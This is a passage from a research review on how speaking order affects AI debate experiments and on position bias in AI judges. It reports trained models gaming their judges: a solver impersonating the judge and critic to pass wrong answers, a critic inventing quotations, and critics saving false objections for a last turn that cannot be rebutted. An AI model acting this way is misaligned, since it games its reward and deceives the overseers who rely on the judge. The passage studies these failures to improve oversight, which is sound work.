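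Capra and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with zero-sum games. In 2016, Penczynski found that people playing hide-and-seek reasoned with more sophistication when they moved in a known order, with the moves hidden, than when they moved simultaneously. In matching pennies, Camerer and Karjalainen found that the player who wins if the coins differ preferred to pick heads or tails when going first, but to let a random device choose when going second. Order can therefore affect how people play even when their interests are completely opposed, but neither finding shows a first-mover advantage.

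In theory, any such advantage would have to come from a mistake, since either player can secure the value of the game by randomising. Human and model debaters may well make mistakes, and language models may have picked up human habits about turn-taking from their training text. But the participants in these experiments were people choosing from a short list of options or naming a number, which is very different from writing an argument. A designer could test for the effect by running the same simultaneous debates with and without numbering the debaters in the prompts, and comparing who wins.

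## Experiments comparing sequential and simultaneous AI debates

There are only a few experiments on how turn order affects debates between AI systems, and their results conflict. In the oldest, the judge did not know the order of the arguments.

### The pixel game of 2018

Irving and colleagues took the images for their pixel game from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Before the debates, they trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels until it could identify 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge during the search.

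The table covers both versions of the game, the one in which any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar and the one in which the liar had to name a false digit at the start. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the win rate of the program that moved second, averaged over the games in which it was honest and those in which it lied.

| | Honest program first | Honest program second | Average for honest program | Win rate of second mover |
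|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 pixels, any wrong digit counts** | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| **6 pixels, any wrong digit counts** | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 57.1% |
| **4 pixels, answers fixed in advance** | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| **6 pixels, answers fixed in advance** | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% | 51.5% |

Moving second helped in every version, as the strategy-stealing argument predicts. The judge couldn't tell who had moved second, so the advantage must have come from seeing the other program's pixels before choosing. Even the 3-point gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because MNIST's test set contains 10,000 images. In the hardest version, an honest program that went first did little better than random pixels (51.0% against 48.2%).

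Fixing the answers in advance shrinks the gap because the honest program then already knows most of what it would learn by going second. Suppose the image is a 4. A liar who hasn't named a digit can push the judge towards any wrong one. An honest program that moves last can see which wrong digit is ahead and reveal a pixel that counts against that digit. If it moves first, it has to guard against all nine wrong digits, and the liar can exploit whichever one it hasn't ruled out. Once the liar has named 9, the honest program knows which digit to rule out, so it learns much less from seeing the liar's pixels.

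The four-pixel results fit this explanation. Fixing the answers raised the honest program's win rate by 33 percentage points when it moved first and by 18 when it moved second. Win rates near 100% also leave less room for a gap, but that doesn't fully explain why the gap shrank, since moving second multiplied the honest program's odds of winning by 2.1 when any wrong digit counted and by only 1.3 when the answers were fixed.

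Most later debates assign each side an answer, so the fixed-answer rows are more comparable to them. But debaters in a written debate can do things that debaters in the pixel game can't, such as introduce a false claim in the last turn. The size of the effect in the pixel game is therefore a poor guide to its size in a written debate.

### A comparison of accuracy

Kenton and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous debates in 2024. Their debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. The questions came from nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Judges were about equally accurate in both formats, with no significant difference, and they concluded that the extra reply Bob gets as the second debater in the sequential format was unimportant.

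That conclusion is safe for accuracy, but accuracy can stay the same while turn order decides many debates. Let *a* be the honest debater's win rate when it goes first and *b* its win rate when it goes second. If each happens equally often, then:

- The judge's accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/2.
- The second debater's win rate is 1/2 + (*b* − *a*)/2.

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two rates, while the order effect depends on their difference, so neither can be calculated from the other alone. Accuracy is the same in all the invented debates below.

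| Honest debater wins when first | Honest debater wins when second | Accuracy | Second debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| 55% | 95% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | 45% |

Switching from simultaneous to sequential turns lowers accuracy if going second helps liars more than honest debaters, and raises it if the reverse is true. Kenton and colleagues did not find a difference in accuracy, which suggests that going second helped both about equally, or helped neither.

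It may have helped neither, because replies seem to have had little effect in these debates. When Kenton and colleagues cut simultaneous debates from three rounds to one, accuracy didn't change significantly, even though a single simultaneous round contains no replies. They also read 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. If the judge overlooks good replies, it is unlikely to give Bob much credit for an extra one.

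The comparison could also have missed a modest difference. Each task had 128 questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Pooling tasks narrows the margin, but an effect of 2 or 3 points could still go undetected.

### A comparison of win rates

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues measured who won debates about 145 questions without established answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Four models debated each other in every pairing: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates.

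Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, two per question, and each model opened one of the two. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145. The second debater won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings. Significance at the usual 5% level takes at least 163 wins, or 56%, and Carro and colleagues describe the actual counts as very unlikely to arise by chance. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates. When one debater is much better, fewer debates are probably close enough for turn order to decide.

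Carro and colleagues call this a judge bias towards the second debater. But a judge could favour Bob because he had the last word, because he had read Alice's argument and wrote a better one, or because his text appeared lower on the page. The judge might also have preferred Bob's position, which is a serious possibility given how the debaters got their positions.

### How the opening debater got its position

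In the sequential debates, the opener chose its side after reading a description of the judge. Carro and colleagues wrote the descriptions to clash with the model's own views so they could test whether it would abandon those views to please the judge. For example, when the model put duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

The models often changed sides, but did so much less when they read no description of the judge. The description didn't match the real judge, which Carro and colleagues gave no personality and told to be objective. The opening debater might therefore argue for revenge to a judge with no preference for it, while its opponent defended the more conventional view.

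Other results in the same paper suggest that this mattered. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they had believed beforehand. The judge sided with the same position on a given question in 85.9% of sequential debates on average, regardless of who was debating. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

Repeating each debate with the other model choosing and opening gave each model a turn at opening, but it didn't give each position one.

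| Positions the models choose | Debate that Alice opens | Debate that Bob opens | Position that opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose revenge** | Alice defends revenge, Bob defends duty | Bob defends revenge, Alice defends duty | Revenge both times |
| **Alice chooses revenge, Bob chooses duty** | Alice defends revenge, Bob defends duty | Bob defends duty, Alice defends revenge | Each position once |

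If the judge ignores order and always rules for duty, the second debater wins both debates in the top row and one of the two in the bottom row. So if openers tend to choose unpopular positions, going second will look like an advantage.

A judge who ignores order could still favor the second debater. By a rough calculation, if the judge picks the more popular position 86% of the time, the second debater would win 56% of the debates when questions on which both models chose the unpopular position outnumber those on which both chose the popular one by 17 percentage points. A gap that large is plausible, given how often the descriptions changed the models' choices. But the actual counts were above the minimum needed for significance, so the gap would have to be larger to explain the whole effect.

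The debates are public, so somebody could check this. On questions where the two models chose opposite positions, as in the bottom row, each model defends the same position in both debates and only the order changes. If the second debater still wins well over half of those debates, the choice of position doesn't explain its advantage.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different quantities. Carro and colleagues used questions without right answers, so they couldn't measure accuracy, while Kenton and colleagues based their conclusion about turn style on accuracy alone. If going second raises every debater's chance of winning by a few percentage points, whether or not the debater is honest, both findings follow.

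The 2025 experiment shows how averaging can hide an order effect. Carro and colleagues rated each model's persuasiveness with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players, and averaged over which model opened. The top two models had similar scores in sequential and simultaneous debates (108 and 111 for o3, 6 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4), so their scores alone would give no reason to suspect that turn order mattered. But GPT-4o went from −60 in sequential debates to −35 in simultaneous ones, and Gemini went from −54 to −88, so the bottom two swapped places.

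The effect of speaking order may also depend on the subject of the debate. A judge can sometimes check who is right about an arithmetic question, but a strong closing statement may be enough to decide a debate about a moral dilemma. Nobody has tested both kinds of question under the same protocol and reported win rates by speaking position.

### Why later experiments use simultaneous turns

In 2026, Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous turns, citing their earlier evidence that sequential debate can favour the second speaker. Their debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also used simultaneous turns for their main results, although they found no significant difference between the two formats.

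Because of the problem with positions, the evidence for the 2026 choice of simultaneous rounds is weaker than it looks, but there is a good practical reason for the choice. In a simultaneous round, unlike a sequential exchange, experimenters can show the judge the arguments in both orders, which lets them measure position bias and average it out. This turned out to be necessary because several of the weaker judges in 2026 strongly favoured whichever argument they read first.

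Simultaneous turns also deprive the judge of a reply that might have helped. The 2026 experiments can't show how much this matters because they had no sequential version for comparison.

### Human judges who favoured the first speaker

A recent experiment with human judges found an order effect in the opposite direction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue about who committed the crime in a detective story, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The two sides took turns describing the scene, making their accusations and rebutting each other. Each of 369 participants read one debate in its original speaking order, without seeing the story, and picked a side.

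Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second, so the first speaker won about 61% of the verdicts. The experiment's main purpose was to test rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding, which shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. In debates without these tricks, the accuracy gap between the two speaking orders was wider, at 75% against 32%.

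The sample of judges is large, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed greatly in difficulty, with accuracy of 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% among participants who explained their verdicts. If the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two easiest stories, difficulty alone would give average accuracies of about 69% and 40%, a wider gap than Liu and colleagues found overall. The chance of that arrangement is one in six, because there are six ways to choose two stories out of four.

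Equally, the stories may have seemed easy or hard because of who spoke first. Four stories are too few to separate these explanations, however many people judge them. Liu and colleagues report a highly significant difference (*p* < 0.001), but their test treats every participant as independent evidence and doesn't allow for differences between stories.

Most of these debates were also not quite sequential. To add a trick, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so a participant might read a reply to an argument that had since changed. Only the four debates without tricks were complete exchanges, and 72 people judged those.

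The rules may also have made speaking last less valuable. Rebuttals couldn't introduce new evidence, so the last speaker couldn't end with a new claim, as Bob did in the holiday debate. If the first-speaker advantage is real, one explanation is that people form a view of the case from the opening account and then interpret later arguments to fit it.

### Discussions without a judge

Studies in which models talk to each other without a judge also tend to find that early speakers have more influence. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports results for all six speaking orders of three models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican had opened, and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, it made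 little difference whether a partisan or the neutral participant had spoken first.

Xu and colleagues found that a strong model had less influence when it spoke after two weaker ones. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable restored some of its lost influence and made the group's final answers more accurate. This supports the idea that first speakers gain because others give way to them, which Carro and colleagues instructed their debaters not to do.

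### The missing experiment

No experiment has varied what the opponent sees independently of what the judge knows. The table shows the evidence on win rates in each of the four cases.

| | Opponent sees the current argument | Opponent doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge knows the move order** | Second debater favoured in Carro and colleagues, but openers chose their positions; first speaker favoured in Liu and colleagues, but with only four stories | No evidence |
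| **Judge doesn't know the move order** | Second mover won 51.5% to 58.7% of pixel games in Irving and colleagues | Simultaneous debates with swapped arguments, where neither side counts as second |

An experiment to fill in the table could work as follows:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and assign the two answers to two copies of one model. Nobody picks a position, so position can't get mixed up with order.
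2. Debate every question twice in each of the four cases, once with the honest debater writing first and once with it writing second.
3. Either include the first debater's current argument in the second debater's prompt or leave it out. Change nothing else in the prompt, and avoid names such as "the second debater".
4. Have another model rewrite every argument as a list of self-contained claims, in all four cases, so that phrases like "my opponent has just said" don't reveal the order.
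5. Shuffle the arguments within each round before the judge reads them. In half the cases, add a label saying which was written first.
6. After the verdict, ask the judge to guess who wrote first. If unlabelled debates produce guesses that are better than chance, the judge wasn't really order-blind.
7. Report the honest debater's win rate when first and when second, which together give both accuracy and the second debater's win rate.

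The most informative comparison is between the two cases in which the opponent sees the current argument. If the second debater's advantage comes from the judge knowing the order, the second debater's win rate should fall to about 50% when the labels are removed. If the advantage comes from being able to reply, it should remain, as it did in the pixel game. It could also grow, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, where a judge who can't see the order has to let more replies win.

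Putting time stamps on sealed statements would isolate the judge's own reaction to order. If the later argument still wins more than half the time, the judge is probably giving it credit for being a rebuttal when it isn't one.

Step 4 is the weak point because rewriting could remove some of what makes a reply effective, such as a direct quotation of the opponent's mistake. A researcher could measure this loss by running some sequential debates with the original wording and comparing the results.

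The existing debates may be enough to answer part of the question. Kenton and colleagues used the same layout in both formats, so Bob's position on the page helped or hurt him equally in each. If he won more often in the sequential debates, the difference would show how much he gained from reading Alice's current argument, even if judge accuracy was the same.

A full experiment would need roughly 1,600 debates in each condition to distinguish a 55% win rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence. Detecting an advantage of 1.5 percentage points, like the one in the pixel game with fixed answers, would take about 17,000. Most studies with human judges could not run that many debates, but studies with AI judges could, since Kenton and colleagues generated about five million model responses for their 2024 study.

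## Training runs in which one side has a fixed turn

Most of the language models in these comparisons had never received a reward for winning a debate, and a model without that training can have an advantage but rarely use it. Suppose Bob speaks last, and a false closing claim, like the one about the airline, raises his chance of winning from 40% to 90%. If he makes such a claim in only 2% of debates, his overall win rate is 41%, and only a very large experiment would detect the extra percentage point.

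In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If each stage of training doubled the odds that Bob makes a false closing claim, then after six stages he would make such a claim in 57% of debates and win 68% of all debates, with the rules and judge unchanged.

Training doesn't always make an advantage larger, because Alice learns too. Training can also fail to find good strategies. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), small models trained in prover-estimator debate settled on degenerate strategies even though the rewards followed the theory.

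### A critic who always comes second

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged and which could solve about two-thirds of the competition mathematics problems alone. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Alice, the generator, wrote the solution and in some runs a rebuttal, and Bob was the critic. Both reasoned privately before writing. The judge read the exchange and decided, eight separate times, whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

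In the baseline runs, Alice wrote a solution and the judge scored it without hearing from Bob. Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice directly on the answer key to estimate the best achievable result.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| **Alice alone, scored by the judge** | 72.6% |
| **Alice and Bob, scored by the judge** | 74.7% |
| **Alice alone, scored with the answer key** | 77.3% |

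Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The more important difference came after the peak. When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. In one problem, about the order in which a secretary could type nine letters, she answered 128 instead of 704. She then invented comments from the judge and from Bob, who "can't find flaws", and the real judge accepted her answer. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions included such impersonations. With a real Bob in the debate, she didn't pick up this habit, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate,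 which may explain part of the delay.

### Word limits and the last word

In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he came to win on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues say Bob has the advantage because he can read Alice's solution and adapt his critique to it, while she has to prepare for any critique he might write.

They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. Training went similarly under all three limits, and Bob no longer took over. At 150 words he used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

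Bob could still make a good point in 100 words. In one debate with that limit, Alice's solution depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots. She had checked a condition on the equation's derivative, not the roots themselves. Bob pointed out that the cubic has only one real root at her chosen value, and the judge correctly ruled against her. But some errors take more words to explain, so a word limit may also prevent Bob from exposing wrong solutions.

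Bob's instructions made little difference by late in training. One version told him to confirm correct solutions, and early on he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because conceding lowered his reward. An experiment with the untrained model would have shown a critic that agreed much more often.

Bob's advantage may be harmless, because developers would keep only Alice's first response when they deployed the model. Suppose a correct solution would win 60% of verdicts and an incorrect one 30%. If Bob's last word lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, the gap is still 30 points, so Alice has the same reason to solve problems correctly. If Bob wins 99% of verdicts against both kinds of solution, she has almost nothing to learn from. A designer should look at the gap between the win rates of correct and incorrect solutions as well as at Bob's overall win rate.

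Adding a rebuttal gives Alice the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from the rebuttal with the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Alice did best with both Bob's critique and her rebuttal, less well with the critique alone, and worst without Bob. With the rebuttal, her accuracy was nearly the same as under the standard judge without a rebuttal.

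The debates themselves were less encouraging, because Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and she replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge did, however, pay more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. The rebuttal let Alice speak last, but it also gave her more words, and only in these debates was the judge told to ignore who spoke last. Any of these changes could have helped.

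### Critics who save their objection

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained a similar pair of roles in 2026 on easier mathematics problems. Solutions became more accurate in that study too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques. It harshly condemned every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The longer version of that experiment had four turns: a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final critique. The critic learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then to declare it wrong in the last turn, which left the other debater with nothing to rebut. The results come from a single training run for each protocol and judge, so they don't show how often critics learn to do this, but a critic has a clear incentive to save its objection until the other debater can't reply.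 The table uses invented numbers for the chance that an objection convinces the judge.

| Bob's objection | Alice can reply | Alice can't reply |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 75% | 80% |
| **False** | 20% | 70% |

Bob gains 50 percentage points by saving a false objection for later, but only 5 by saving a true one.

One proposed fix is to forbid new arguments in the last speech. American policy debate, a student competition format, has this rule for its closing speeches. It also reverses the speaking order for those speeches, so the side that opened the debate closes it. In an AI debate, the judge would have to know which speech came last and compare it with the earlier ones. A judge who can't recognise a false objection may not be able to tell whether it is new, either. The rule also doesn't help in a debate with only one critique, because all of Bob's objections are new.

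Another proposal is to let a debater give up part of the reward for an extra round. Suppose an extra round requires giving up 0.1 of the reward, and Bob has just made an objection. If the objection is false, a reply would raise Alice's chance of winning from 30% to 80%, so she should take the extra round. If it is true, a reply would raise her chance only from 20% to 25%, so she should keep her reward. When both debaters want another round, a random draw can decide which of them gives up part of the reward. Bob might use an extra round to make another false objection, so this proposal probably works best together with a ban on new arguments.

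Simultaneous closing statements would prevent Bob from adapting his last speech to Alice's, but both debaters could still save a claim for the end.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing the models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. They then estimated what would happen if Alice always used the best-scoring solution from a sample of about ten, and if Bob chose his critiques the same way.

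The main experiments covered 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. On the programming questions, selecting Alice's solutions by the judge's score alone made her win more often but answer less accurately. Adding Bob as a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting his best critiques made almost no further difference.

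Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, considered it essential to train Alice and the critic together, because in their preliminary experiments Alice did no better with a critic that never changed than with no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that selection works on one question at a time, so Alice can't learn over thousands of problems how to get past the same critic, and Bob can't learn to use a rare trick more often. If 2% of his critiques would make a false closing claim, a sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including one.

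Arcadia Alignment also found that giving Alice the last word, through a rebuttal, made her more accurate on programming questions and puzzles. On Lean proofs, she won more often with a rebuttal but was less accurate, so a solver who speaks last may mislead the judge, as a critic can.

### Training without a fixed turn

Arnesen, Rein and Michael had trained debaters with simultaneous turns two years earlier, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a question about a short story that the judge couldn't read. The judge saw the debaters in random order. Neither debater had a critic's role or a final turn that the other didn't get, so there was no turn-order advantage for training to amplify.

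Training did make the debaters better at winning. Against models from other stages of training, the initial model won 31% of debates and the fully trained one won 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. But replies seemed to contribute little, since judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when they read both sides' cases from models that had never seen each other's arguments.

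Arnesen and colleagues' results suggest that debate training can help a judge without giving either side the last word. They don't establish that simultaneous turns prevent a critic from taking over, because the experiment used a smaller model, a different training method and a task in which quotations could settle many questions.

### Last word, role or length

Bob's near-total success without word limits has at least three possible explanations. He spoke last, so he could adapt to Alice's solution and she couldn't answer him. As the critic, he only had to find one convincing flaw, while she had to defend every step. He could also write at length, and the judge was biased towards longer texts.

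Length clearly mattered, because Bob no longer won almost every debate once he had a word limit, although he was still the critic and still spoke last. But a limit would also weaken an advantage from speaking last, because a short critique has room for fewer claims that Alice can't answer. Wells and colleagues' critic came to dominate despite a limit of 768 tokens per turn, or about 550 words. That is far more than 150 words, and their judge was a weaker model.

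Some evidence suggests that Bob's role matters too. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant attacking Alice's solution or supporting it. He still spoke last but learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Speaking last therefore didn't give him full control of the verdict. However, Alice was fixed in this experiment, so Bob's progress isn't directly comparable with that in the main runs.

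A critic may also benefit if the judge takes its word. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that untrained critics helped in three of five pairings. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's opinion rather than trust it as testimony.

The critic's role isn't always the stronger one. In the physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (*Writeup*) noticed that honest debaters did worse when they had to attack a misleading argument than when they could build their own, so the researchers had each side build an argument and attack the other's. The comparisons below would help separate the three explanations.

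| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaking last** | Give Alice the same total number of words, either all in her solution or partly in a rebuttal | Bob wins less often when Alice has a rebuttal |
| **Critic's role** | Replace Bob in some runs with a supporter who also reads the solution and writes last, but earns reward when the judge accepts it | The critic changes many more verdicts than the supporter |
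| **Length** | Rewrite a trained Bob's critiques at 50, 150 and 500 words without changing the objections | The longer versions win more often |

The first two comparisons need separate training runs because untrained debaters may not use the advantage. The judge's instructions should otherwise stay the same, as should the word limits on Bob and the supporter. Researchers should also report Bob's win rate separately for correct and incorrect solutions, since the designer wants a critic who wins mostly against incorrect ones.

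### Why the judge can tell who came second

Hiding the order of arguments from the judge is hardly possible in these debates. Replies tend to reveal the order of any sequential debate, and here even rewriting both texts as lists of separate claims wouldn't hide it. The judge would still have to know which list was the solution in order to rule on its final answer, and a critique can only come after the solution it attacks.

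For debates with a rebuttal, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to disregard the order of the arguments instead of hiding it, so both debaters could reply as before.

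## What a judge gains and loses by not knowing the order

Hiding the order from a judge, or telling the judge to disregard it, makes sense if the judge would otherwise use it badly. People usually worry that a judge will favour an argument because of where it appears. Researchers have measured this bias in many AI judges, but hiding who wrote first doesn't remove it. The order can also be useful evidence because it shows which claims an opponent had a chance to answer.

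### Position bias in AI judges

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two texts twice, in opposite orders. A judge who picks a different winner the second time was wrong at least once. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. They kept every summary to about a tenth of the article's length because judges tend to prefer longer texts. When the four AI judges had to pick a winner, they picked a different one after the order was reversed on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

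Contradictions alone don't prove bias, because a judge who tossed a coin each time would choose the same position twice in half of all pairs. That judge would choose the first position as often as the second, while a biased judge would choose one more often than the other. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the counts below for three judges on SummEval, a standard collection of news summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first text both times | Chose the second text both times |
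|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1 | 794 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 27 | 273 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 38 | 68 |

Small models can be less consistent than a coin flip when two answers swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. If a judge prefers the same answer in both orders, its verdict should change from "first" to "second", or the reverse, when the answers are swapped. Verdicts failed to reverse in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

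The direction of the bias can depend on the prompt's layout. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 was about 52 times as likely to choose the first summary both times as to choose the second both times. When they put the article after the summaries, it favoured the second by a factor of 3.6. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A designer who measures a judge's bias and then rearranges the prompt may therefore correct for the bias in the wrong direction.

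The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. This matters for debate training, because two copies of one model will often argue about equally well. The affected pairs may also be hard to spot in advance, since the pairs that received contradictory verdicts from judges in the Guardian experiment were hardly more alike than the others.

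Khan and colleagues found the same bias in debates in 2024. It was largest in their weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and an early version of GPT-4 without chat training always preferred answer A. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident, on average, about verdicts that it reversed when the order was swapped. But it was more than 98% confident in about a quarter of these cases, so a designer can't rely on low confidence to reveal the bias.

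### Position bias in people

The classic experiment on people dates from 1959, when the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell used an edited trial transcript. They put the plaintiff's case in one block and the defendant's in another, and varied the delays:

- People who received the blocks a week apart, and gave their opinion straight after the second, tended to favour the side they had met last. Psychologists call this recency.
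- People who received both blocks together, and gave their opinion a week later, tended to favour the side they had met first. This is called primacy.
- With no delay, or with both delays, neither side had a clear advantage.

Someone judging an AI debate usually reads the whole exchange in one sitting and decides immediately, so Miller and Campbell's results give little reason to expect a large effect in either direction. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. They showed very little position bias when they read debates, and more when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. But that test used just 47 questions.

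The first-speaker advantage that Liu and colleagues found is much larger, but it doesn't measure position bias, because nobody read the same speeches in reverse order. They also found that when a debater used a rhetorical trick, people sided with that debater 67% of the time if the debater spoke first and 50% of the time if the debater spoke second. This comparison uses the same four stories, so it has the same weakness.

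### Balancing the bias

Hiding the move order doesn't remove position bias, because the judge still reads one argument first. In the Guardian experiment, the judges favoured particular positions even though the summaries had no move order.

A designer can balance the bias by choosing the presentation order at random or by having the judge decide each debate in both orders. Suppose a judge decides 60 out of 100 debates on their content and, in the other 40, picks whichever argument comes first. With a random order, Alice would win about 20 of those 40, give or take three. If the judge reads both orders, each of the 40 produces one verdict for Alice and one for Bob, so she gets exactly half. Neither method favours either debater on average, but the verdicts in those 40 debates still don't show who argued better, because neither method helps the judge notice what it missed.

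In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared using a random order with using both orders. Using both made no significant difference to average accuracy and slightly reduced the variance. The judges' average preference for one position didn't change, as expected, since swapping the order only changes who benefits from it. Because of these results, they relied on a random order.

Khan and colleagues had recommended judging both orders. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team always put the correct answer first when it used a single order. A judge who favoured the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was, and swapping would have corrected this. Kenton and colleagues randomised their single order, so swapping had less to correct. Khan and colleagues also reused the same text for the reversed order, while Kenton and colleagues generated new debates, so their test may understate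 how much changing only the order makes the verdicts more consistent.

In training, judging both orders makes the rewards less noisy. When position decides a debate, a single random order gives Alice a reward of 1 or 0 by luck, whereas averaging the two orders gives her 0.5. Her expected reward is the same, but judging both orders takes twice as many verdicts. If debates are cheap to generate, a designer might do better to spend the same money on judging twice as many of them once each, but judging each debate twice makes more sense if they are expensive.

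A human judge who has read a debate in one order can't read it in the other as if for the first time, so different people have to judge each order. Carro and colleagues gave each participant in their 2026 study only one debate.

Another approach is to make the judge less likely to rely on position. Zarei and colleagues let their judges declare a tie and asked them to compare the summaries on separate criteria before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, and a judge who declared every debate a tie would be perfectly consistent without ever identifying the better argument.

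### What the order tells a judge

In a sequential debate, a judge needs to know the order of arguments to tell whether a debater left a claim unanswered because they had no good answer or because they had no turn left.

Suppose half of all the claims debaters make are true, and an opponent who has a chance to reply refutes eight out of nine false claims and none of the true ones. Of 100 claims the opponent could reply to, the 50 true ones and about 6 false ones go unanswered, so an unanswered claim is about 90% likely to be true. If the opponent had no chance to reply, an unanswered claim is still only 50% likely to be true. A judge who knows the order can tell which figure applies. If unanswered claims are split equally between the two situations, a judge who doesn't know the order has to use 70% for all of them.

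A judge who has no other evidence, and accepts any claim that is more likely true than false, would be right 70% of the time whether or not they knew the order. Knowing the order helps when the judge has other evidence to combine with it. Suppose 60% of false claims and 30% of true ones sound suspicious. The table shows 200 unanswered claims, half of which the opponent could have answered.

| Unanswered claims | True | False | Judge who knows the order | Order-blind judge |
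|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent could reply, claim sounds fine** | 63 | 4 | Accepts, 63 right | Accepts, 63 right |
| **Opponent could reply, claim sounds suspicious** | 27 | 6 | Accepts, 27 right | Accepts, 27 right |
| **Opponent couldn't reply, claim sounds fine** | 35 | 20 | Accepts, 35 right | Accepts, 35 right |
| **Opponent couldn't reply, claim sounds suspicious** | 15 | 30 | Rejects, 30 right | Accepts, 15 right |

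The order-blind judge can't separate the two groups of suspicious claims. Together they contain 42 true claims and 36 false ones, so the judge accepts them all. The judge who knows the order rejects the suspicious claims that nobody had a chance to answer, and is right about 155 of the 200 claims (77.5%), compared with 140 (70%) for the order-blind judge.

Hiding the order also changes what training rewards. Suppose a debater's reward is the judge's degree of belief in their claim. Alice makes a claim early in the debate, Bob makes one in the final speech, and neither claim is answered. A judge who knows the order gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.5, while an order-blind judge gives both 0.7. Order-blind judging therefore shifts reward from claims an opponent could have challenged to claims made too late to challenge.

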